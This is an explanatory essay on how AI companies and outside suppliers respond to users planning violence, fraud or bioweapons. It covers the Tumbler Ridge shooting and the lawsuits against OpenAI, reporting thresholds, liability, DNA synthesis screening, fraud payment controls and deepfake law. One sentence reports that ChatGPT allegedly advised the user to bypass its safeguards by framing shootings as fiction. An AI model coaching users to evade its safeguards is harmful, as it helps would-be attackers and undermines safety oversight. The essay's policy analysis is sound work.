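The provider of a hosted model can see what people ask for, so its staff sometimes learn that a user may be planning to hurt someone. They then have to decide whether to do anything beyond refusing to help. One such decision at OpenAI has led to dozens of lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

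In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and employees debated whether to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company made no report because staff saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

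On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Sources agree that eight victims died but differ on how many people were injured. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the police's early figure of about 25, while The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) gives 27. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had also used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

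In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary described OpenAI's changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer someone to the police even if that person has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks on the automated monitoring's thresholds.

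OpenAI had begun some of these changes "several months ago", so they probably came before the shooting. If they did, reviewing recent bans under the new rules might have led OpenAI to report the account to the police in time. O'Leary mentions no such review. A company that lowers its threshold could probably do one with little effort, since it has already found the accounts.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

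Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge suits in the federal court for northern California. Families of victims filed seven in April, and people who lived through the shooting filed thirty more on September 2. Eby said OpenAI brought on the September suits by walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). On September 21 the province and the local school board filed their own suit. They want the court to make OpenAI pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, and change how it handles violent conversations.

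OpenAI admits that it banned the account and did not report it, but most of the other claims are allegations. The plaintiffs say that the safety team recommended telling the police and that senior managers chose only to ban the account. They also say that ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the user's violent thoughts. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

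*Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a judge refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, but let the parties black out instructions for making weapons. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report the account, and no one has shown that calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

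### What each response does to a determined person

| Response | What the person loses | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | One answer | Reword it, or ask another model |
| Warn the user or pause the account | Some time, and the belief that nobody is watching | Wait, or hide the purpose better |
| Ban the user | An account and its history | Open another account or change provider |
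| Keep watching | Nothing at first | Carry on while the evidence grows |
| Tell other AI companies | The easiest alternatives | Use a false identity or an open-weight model |
| Tell the police | Secrecy, and perhaps weapons or freedom | Depends on what the police find and may lawfully do |

OpenAI uses most of these. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the model should refuse dangerous requests, software flags worrying accounts, and trained staff then read the conversations in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, send the case for a deeper investigation, or ban the user, who may appeal. In rare cases OpenAI notifies the parents of a teenager who seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI announced two milder steps in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly,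 according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

Refusals seem to have changed little in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a series of cautious answers, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

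OpenAI cites these numbers in its defence, and they suggest that its safeguards often worked as designed. But if she did what she said, the refusals drove her to a competitor. The updates she disliked came out in the autumn of 2025, so she was on her second account by then. It is very unusual for a chatbot to refuse one person hundreds of times, so monitoring that added up the refusals might have led staff to her again.

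Banning a user removes their account but doesn't change their intentions. It makes trying a little harder, which hardly matters to someone who is prepared to die. Banned users also learn that the company has noticed them, and the company can no longer monitor them unless it recognises them when they return. Bans work much better against a fraud gang, which loses income every day it spends rebuilding.

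Warnings and pauses make most sense for people who have not made up their minds, such as an angry teenager who may calm down in a week. Someone with a settled plan mainly learns from them to be more careful. A message to a parent can achieve more than either, because a parent can do things an AI company cannot, such as lock up a gun or take the teenager to a doctor.

Watching a dangerous user without stepping in lets a company keep collecting evidence, and it is often the best way to learn who a state's hackers are and what they want. But when the user might kill someone, watching means continuing to serve a person the company already suspects. One of the province's claims is *negligent entrustment*, which means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. The province alleges that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had already cut off for violent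 misuse. A company should therefore watch only for a short time and for a reason, such as a request from the police, and should give only safe answers meanwhile.

Warning other companies is the most direct way to prevent a banned user from simply taking the same questions to another chatbot. Technology companies already share warnings about people who sexually exploit children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes coordination across many organisations as well established in this field, and cites Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about accounts that break child-safety rules.

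There seems to be no public equivalent for users who may be planning a shooting. In July 2026, the US government announced a coordination group for AI developers and essential services, but Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a way to share information about software vulnerabilities, not about people.

If companies share lists of dangerous users, a mistaken entry could lock someone out of all the major chatbots instead of just one, with no obvious place to appeal. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has reviewed, deleting entries after a set time, and treating an entry as a reason to look at an account rather than as grounds for a ban.

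### When to call the police

A report to the police is the only one of the six responses that can bring in someone with the power to search a house or take away a gun. This makes it the most useful response against a real attacker, but also the most harmful if the person reported isn't one.

A company can compare the two effects. Reporting a user does more good than harm if

r × s × H > (1 − r) × F

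Whether a company should report a user to the police depends on the chance that the user would really attack, the chance that a report would prevent the attack, the harm the attack would do, and the harm a report does to someone harmless. Suppose an attack does 100,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit, and the police would stop one in ten of the attacks reported to them. A report is then worthwhile if the chance that the user would attack is more than about 1 in 10,000, which is far below any risk one would call credible and imminent.

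If companies reported almost everyone who talks about shooting people, as this seems to favour, the police would visit about 10,000 harmless people for every attacker and would soon stop taking the reports seriously. If that cut s to one in a thousand, r would need to be about 1%. A needless visit can also do much more harm than the example assumes, particularly if armed officers arrive expecting a killer. The best threshold depends on how many reports the police can handle well, and a company cannot work that out alone.

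OpenAI's current rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The old rule was worded similarly but referred to a plan for violence, which is harder to establish than a risk. Someone who writes for weeks about killing without choosing a place or a date could fall under the new rule but not the old one.

OpenAI said in an October 30 post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes the lack of a baseline. Without knowing how many of the people it referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous people it did not report, nobody can tell whether the number is too high or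 too low. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on these referrals in early 2027.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. They go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and reviewers usually only have to recognise an illegal image. Violent talk is mostly legal, so reviewers have to predict what a stranger will do.

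Anthropic's two recent referrals were easier decisions than the one OpenAI faced. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

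Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and a weapon, so even a strict threshold would probably have covered them. In the San Francisco case, the worry is that more than three days passed between the threat and the report. Companies need staff to apply the threshold promptly, including on weekends.

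Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published what its threshold is, who applies it, how quickly they do so, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it. Anthropic has some reason to keep the exact threshold secret, but it could publish the general standard, the time limits and the number of reports, and show the details to an outside auditor.

### The precedent for therapists

The first claim in British Columbia's suit relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and the student killed her. The court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger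 to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

American law does not usually hold one person responsible for another's crimes, but it can where a special relationship exists. In this ruling, the court found such a relationship between therapist and patient. No court has extended this duty to an AI company.

OpenAI denies that it has the same duty as a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person". There are good reasons to distinguish the two. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask questions, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. A therapist may have a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If the user named no victim, OpenAI also had no specific person to warn.

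On the other side, the *Tarasoff* judges knew that therapists often predict violence badly, and they asked only for reasonable care. A person may also tell a chatbot things that no therapist ever hears. The plaintiffs also argue that because OpenAI told the public it detects threats and refers them to the police, it had to do so carefully. This claim, called *negligent undertaking*, does not depend on the comparison with therapists, but it would require evidence that someone relied on OpenAI's statements, which may be hard to find.

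How much a company knew about a user is likely to matter in court. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make when staff had read and banned the user's account.

A legal duty would also have drawbacks. A company that could lose a lawsuit for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, would report too much. Even people who were never reported would lose privacy, because a duty to act on threats would give companies a reason to search conversations for them. The Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests how private such conversations can feel. Some people might stop talking about violent thoughts, including those whom a chatbot could have steered towards a doctor. This effect is plausible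 but hard to measure, because those people would say nothing.

*Tarasoff* also shows how little a report may achieve. The psychologist did call the police, and the woman still died.

A narrow duty to report seems easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious risk to someone's life, and it could protect companies that report in good faith. This duty would cover the Tumbler Ridge decision if the plaintiffs are right about what the safety team recommended, and it would let companies decide how to handle ordinary flags.

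### Who pays when carelessness helps an attacker

An attacker is legally responsible for the attack, but victims often cannot get compensation from the attacker. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, and most fraud gangs are beyond the reach of the courts. Unless someone else is also liable, the victims bear the loss.

To win a negligence case against an AI company, victims of an attack generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. The third is difficult to prove if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so uplift (how much the AI adds to what an attacker could already do) matters to courts as well as to safety researchers.

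Some suits concern what a company failed to report, and others concern what its model wrote. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT drew up a personalised plan for a woman to kill her husband and escape punishment. If that is true, the plaintiff does not need to rely on a duty to warn, because the product itself gave the help. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers by early September 2026.

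The main economic argument for liability is that it gives a company a reason to prevent harm that would otherwise fall on strangers. Suppose better review of flagged accounts would cost $3 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm. If the victims bear all of that harm, the company saves $3 million by doing nothing. If courts make the company pay for 40% of the harm, better review saves it $2 million in damages, which is still less than the review costs. The company has a financial reason to improve its review only if it must pay for more than 60% of the harm.

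Liability can also discourage companies from monitoring users. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) calls it a paradox that a company that examines its users' conversations may bear heavier responsibility than one that doesn't. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm, but leads to $2 million in damages for flagged users whom staff misjudged. If courts never punish a company for failing to monitor, it saves $3 million by not monitoring.

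Courts could remove this incentive by treating a failure to monitor as carelessness too, at least for a large provider that can afford monitoring. Lawmakers could instead protect a company that follows a sound procedure, even when it gets a case wrong. 정 recommends deciding in advance who may report a user and on what evidence, and keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision. The record would help a court tell an honest mistake from indifference. It would also help a company in South Korea defend itself against the claim it may face that reporting a user broke privacy law.

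*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that do harm without being told to, and members of Congress are drafting bills. When someone deliberately misuses AI, a court has a person to blame, but it still has to decide what share the developer should pay.

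In November 2026 the White House's AI task force made recommendations on cyberattacks, and accounts differ on which companies they would protect. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the task force wants to limit the regulatory liability of companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the recommendations encourage regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

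Protecting victims who report is easy to justify. A hospital that expects a fine for admitting a break-in may keep quiet, leaving other hospitals exposed to the same method. But too much protection could reward organisations that neglect known flaws. Protecting the developers would be much harder to justify, because it would weaken their incentive to prevent misuse. The recommendations concern regulators, so they would not by themselves stop private suits like those over Tumbler Ridge.

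A US law already encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by limiting their liability when they do. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the law was due to expire in December. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reports that by early December the administration was preparing a memorandum that would extend similar protection to more voluntary reports, though companies would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. Lawmakers could write a comparable rule for companies that warn one another, or the police, about dangerous users.

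Liability is weakest against the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a careless developer worth $100 billion helped someone start an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most a tenth of that amount, so they would have too little reason to prevent it, however well the courts worked. Governments can require insurance, but no insurer is likely to cover the whole amount. Relying on lawsuits instead of rules leaves the public with most of the risk from misuse on that scale.

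## Which materials and services outside AI can be guarded?

An AI model can advise on a crime, but most attackers also need things that no model can supply, such as a virus sample or a bank account. Whoever supplies these may be able to refuse. A *chokepoint* is a material or service that nearly every attacker of a given kind needs and few suppliers provide. A safeguard at a chokepoint works the same way whether the attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a library.

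A chokepoint is worth guarding only if attackers find it hard to avoid. Guarding one of several easy routes mostly sends attackers to the others, just as steering locks on new British cars sent thieves to cars without them. There also have to be few enough suppliers to check them all. Honest customers should lose little, because in Anderljung and Hazell's formula the benefit lost counts against the harm prevented. Laboratory gloves would make a poor chokepoint. Anyone who works with germs needs them, but thousands of shops sell them, and a shop can't tell from an order for gloves what the buyer plans to do.

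### Why synthetic DNA is worth checking

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of chemical units called *nucleotides*, which come in four kinds. A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

Synthetic DNA can also offer a way around the physical security that protects dangerous germs. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, writes that anyone seeking a natural sample of smallpox would have to break into one of two highly secure sites, in the United States and Russia. But the virus's genetic sequence is freely available online, and in 2017 scientists recreated horsepox, a close relative, from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening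 Policies*, trace the first safeguards to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material and companies began to think about how to prevent misuse.

Synthetic DNA meets the conditions for a chokepoint fairly well. Attackers who can't get a natural sample are likely to need it, and making it takes specialised equipment. The industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members in 10 countries in 2025 (Diggans, 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). Some suppliers don't belong to it, but there are still far fewer DNA suppliers than shops selling everyday goods such as gloves.

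An order also gives the supplier better evidence than an AI company usually gets from a chat. When Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application, the company had only a description of work that somebody might do later. A DNA supplier knows which molecule it will make and where it will send it. Wormuth, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), supports mandatory checks on DNA orders partly because AI is spreading laboratory know-how that once took researchers years to acquire.

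### How a supplier screens an order

Members of the consortium follow a common protocol. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, the protocol covers both the sequences ordered and the customers who order them.

Software checks a sequence by comparing it with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 US framework told suppliers to do this for every stretch of 200 nucleotides. A match does not prove that a sequence is dangerous, because harmless microbes share many genes with harmful relatives.

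Suppliers and officials have disagreed about how to judge the matches. Federal guidance from 2010 proposed classifying a sequence automatically by its single best match. Consortium members instead had a person review every match, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A trained reviewer can recognise a harmless gene that software has flagged, but reviewers cost money, and a company without them can charge less.

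The customer check establishes whether the buyer is a real scientist with a legitimate use for the material. The 2024 framework required suppliers to verify both the person and the institution. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises health department guidance that also asks everyone involved to keep records when a dangerous sequence changes hands. A virologist at a university can usually show what the DNA is for and get it, but someone with no institution who orders the same sequence to a home address should have a much harder time.

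A supplier that checks both the order and the customer can spare most honest customers its most thorough questions by keeping them for orders that raise concerns on both checks. Suppose 1% of honest orders match a dangerous sequence, and the supplier has trouble verifying 2% of honest customers. If the two are unrelated, only 2 honest orders in 10,000 raise both concerns.

Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports a warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that AI-designed sequences can make older screening less effective. Screening companies have updated their software in response, and researchers are developing methods that rely less on resemblance to known genes. This work has to continue for as long as the design tools keep improving, just as classifiers have to be retrained on new jailbreaks.

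### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening, known as NSTM-6. It makes screening a condition of federal research money. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences, directly or through another organisation, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA (a related molecule) from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

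- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The screening requirements take effect in phases, and all will be in force by October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now set standards and test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers.

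The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. New machines must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

If a dangerous order gets through, investigators of a suspicious outbreak could still search eight years of records for anyone who had bought related material. The records therefore raise the risk of getting caught for attackers who expect to survive.

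Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control their staff's purchases.

The policy is weak against lone attackers, who are unlikely to have federal research grants. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are still free to buy from any supplier. The policy can affect them only indirectly, if suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI thinks some may do so, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

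*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made to *Science*. He welcomes the new US policy on synthetic DNA as a start that will make DNA harder to misuse, and he hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. But he thinks some of the wording is vague, and he worries that an attacker could avoid the 50-nucleotide threshold by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers. He also expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety staff at research institutions.

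Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop DNA synthesizers that laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but does not require them to. She adds that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other pandemic preparations.

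These objections are good reasons to extend the policy, but they don't show that it is useless. A person who has to order unusually short pieces and put them together has more work and more chances to fail. The added difficulty matters most for attackers with few skills, since a state programme could buy or build its own machines.

Monrad and colleagues (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes screening, but they concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They support work on screening shorter pieces and securing benchtop machines, although they know of nobody working full-time on securing the machines. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it much less effective.

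### Extending the checks to everyone

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would cover sales to buyers without federal grants. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals to see whether suppliers caught them. Courts could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on a person and $750,000 on a company.

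The bill also addresses Esvelt's worry about orders split among several suppliers. Each supplier would submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, which could detect related orders. The system would have to protect customers' privacy, since a drug company's orders may reveal what it is developing. To limit the burden on honest buyers, suppliers could offer faster review to universities with a good record, and the rules could waive identity checks for customers who order clearly harmless sequences.

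NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and to make the law cover American suppliers' foreign customers. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future administration can revise. NIST's duties under NSTM-6 also depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University, another scientist quoted by 王, is unsure the money will come.

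An open letter in June 2026 had already called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies would gain from such a law because it would make their products safer to sell while other firms did the checking. DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is better evidence that the burden is tolerable because they would bear it. But they would also benefit, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that skip screening.

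No American law can control a foreign supplier that sells to a foreign attacker, and a contagious virus could still reach the United States. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could lead foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

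When some DNA suppliers don't screen orders, security depends partly on attackers not knowing which ones. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets several goals for 2030, including that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that attackers can't easily tell which ones don't. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches nine in ten dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being refused, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen faces almost no risk of that. NSTM-6 needs a public list of certified suppliers so that scientists know where to buy, but the list also makes it easier to guess which suppliers don't screen. Universal screening would remove this problem, which is another argument for a law requiring it.

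### A trial with 153 beginners

These checks matter more if AI can teach beginners to do the laboratory work, because access to materials then becomes one of the main remaining obstacles to an attack. If beginners can't do the work even with AI's help, most of them will fail even if they manage to buy the materials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this question so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is sometimes credited with the trial, probably because one of the paper's twelve authors worked there and described the trial in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

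Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble parts of the process for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and got no instruction except in safety and the use of AI. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

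| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What the researchers had assumed for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The difference in the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, though the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. AI users also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't complete them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

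The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. With these success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the average success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 2.6 times. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

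Newer models might help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one difficult task, only 12 of the 77 AI users had succeeded. That low rate may overstate how hard the manual work was, because many of the others had started from a wrong plan, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so up to 41% of those managed the manual part. The people with good plans may have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

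AI already helps beginners much more with work on a computer. A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as people with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The study had only 57 participants, and answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

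Participants in Active Site's trial got a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, so the trial didn't test whether they could obtain either. For choosing safeguards, that omission matters as much as the results. A real attacker would have to find both, and better advice from an AI model doesn't make a DNA supplier any more willing to fill an order.

Suppose a beginner who has the materials succeeds 2% of the time, and a better model raises this to 10%. If screening stops four in five such people from getting the materials, the overall chance falls back to 2%. This assumes that people who can't get the materials give up, and that AI doesn't help them find another source. Neither is certain, but the example shows why physical checks become more valuable as models improve. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a human-caused outbreak would be about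 twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

An attacker without the manual skills for laboratory work might also try to pay a contract research company or an automated laboratory to run the experiments. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to secure these services, along with supplies of living germs and of *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. A contract laboratory may be a better place for a check than a shop that sells equipment, because its staff can ask what an experiment is for and watch it happen.

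### Following the money in a fraud

A fraud gang can choose among many more suppliers than someone who wants dangerous DNA. It needs a way to reach its victims and a way to get paid. Email addresses, phone numbers and websites are cheap and easy to replace, so payment is usually the better place for a safeguard.

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues collected spam advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and bought some of the products to see who handled the money. The sellers used a huge number of web addresses, but three banks processed the payments for more than 95% of the goods. A seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes, but it takes longer to find a new bank willing to accept card payments for such goods.

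Gangs that trick people into making bank transfers often use *mule accounts*, whose owners pass on the stolen money. The victim's bank can notice that a pensioner is sending her savings to a stranger, and the receiving bank can notice that a student's account has received £40,000 and been emptied within an hour.

Until recently, receiving banks had little reason to look for mule accounts. That changed in the United Kingdom on October 7, 2024, when a rule from the Payment Systems Regulator took effect. Banks and other payment firms must now refund most people who lose money by making a transfer to a fraudster within the country, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five working days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank that holds a mule account loses £5,000 when a victim who sent it £10,000 is refunded in full. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers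 who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, although vulnerable victims have extra protection. Banks can also delay a suspicious payment for up to four working days while they investigate.

The rule has helped victims. In its first three months, firms returned 86% of the money lost in the cases it covered, according to the regulator. In 2023, victims of this kind of fraud got back 62%, according to the trade body UK Finance, although that figure includes some cases the new rule would not cover.

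It is less clear that the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance reported that cases fell by 20% in 2024 while losses fell by only 2%, to about £451 million, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher. The fall in cases is some evidence against the fear that refunds would make customers careless, while the higher losses suggest that gangs concentrated on larger thefts. There is no similar country without such a rule to compare with, so nobody can say how much fraud there would otherwise have been. Gangs can also persuade victims to pay in cryptocurrency or send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover.

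Telephone companies can block calls from abroad that display a false domestic number. They can also prevent strangers from sending text messages under a bank's name. After Singapore set up a register of approved sender names, its government reported 64% fewer scams by text message in the second quarter of 2022 than in the last quarter of 2021. But the total number of scams in Singapore rose by about a third in 2022, so the register evidently protected text messages while scammers succeeded through other channels.

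In 2024, about 70% of British cases of this fraud began on social media and other websites. Platforms can verify advertisers and remove false investment offers, but the British refund rule requires banks, not platforms, to pay. Platforms can even have an incentive to leave scams up, because they earn money from the advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Making platforms share the cost of refunds, as receiving banks already do, would give them a stronger reason to check advertisers.

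App stores and payment firms could have disrupted the dating-app studio described earlier, because they had evidence that was missing from the studio's conversations with Claude. Apple and Google could see the advertising, the customers' complaints and the links between the apps, and a payment firm could see how many customers asked for refunds. These companies could have stopped the business by removing its apps or holding its revenue, even if the studio had switched to running a model on its own computers.

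### Removing sexual deepfakes

A *sexual deepfake* is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Money is a weaker chokepoint here, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not need to pay or earn anything. A free open-weight image model can be enough to make the picture. Much of the harm comes when other people see it, so safeguards on the platforms where people share it are important.

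The US Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply.

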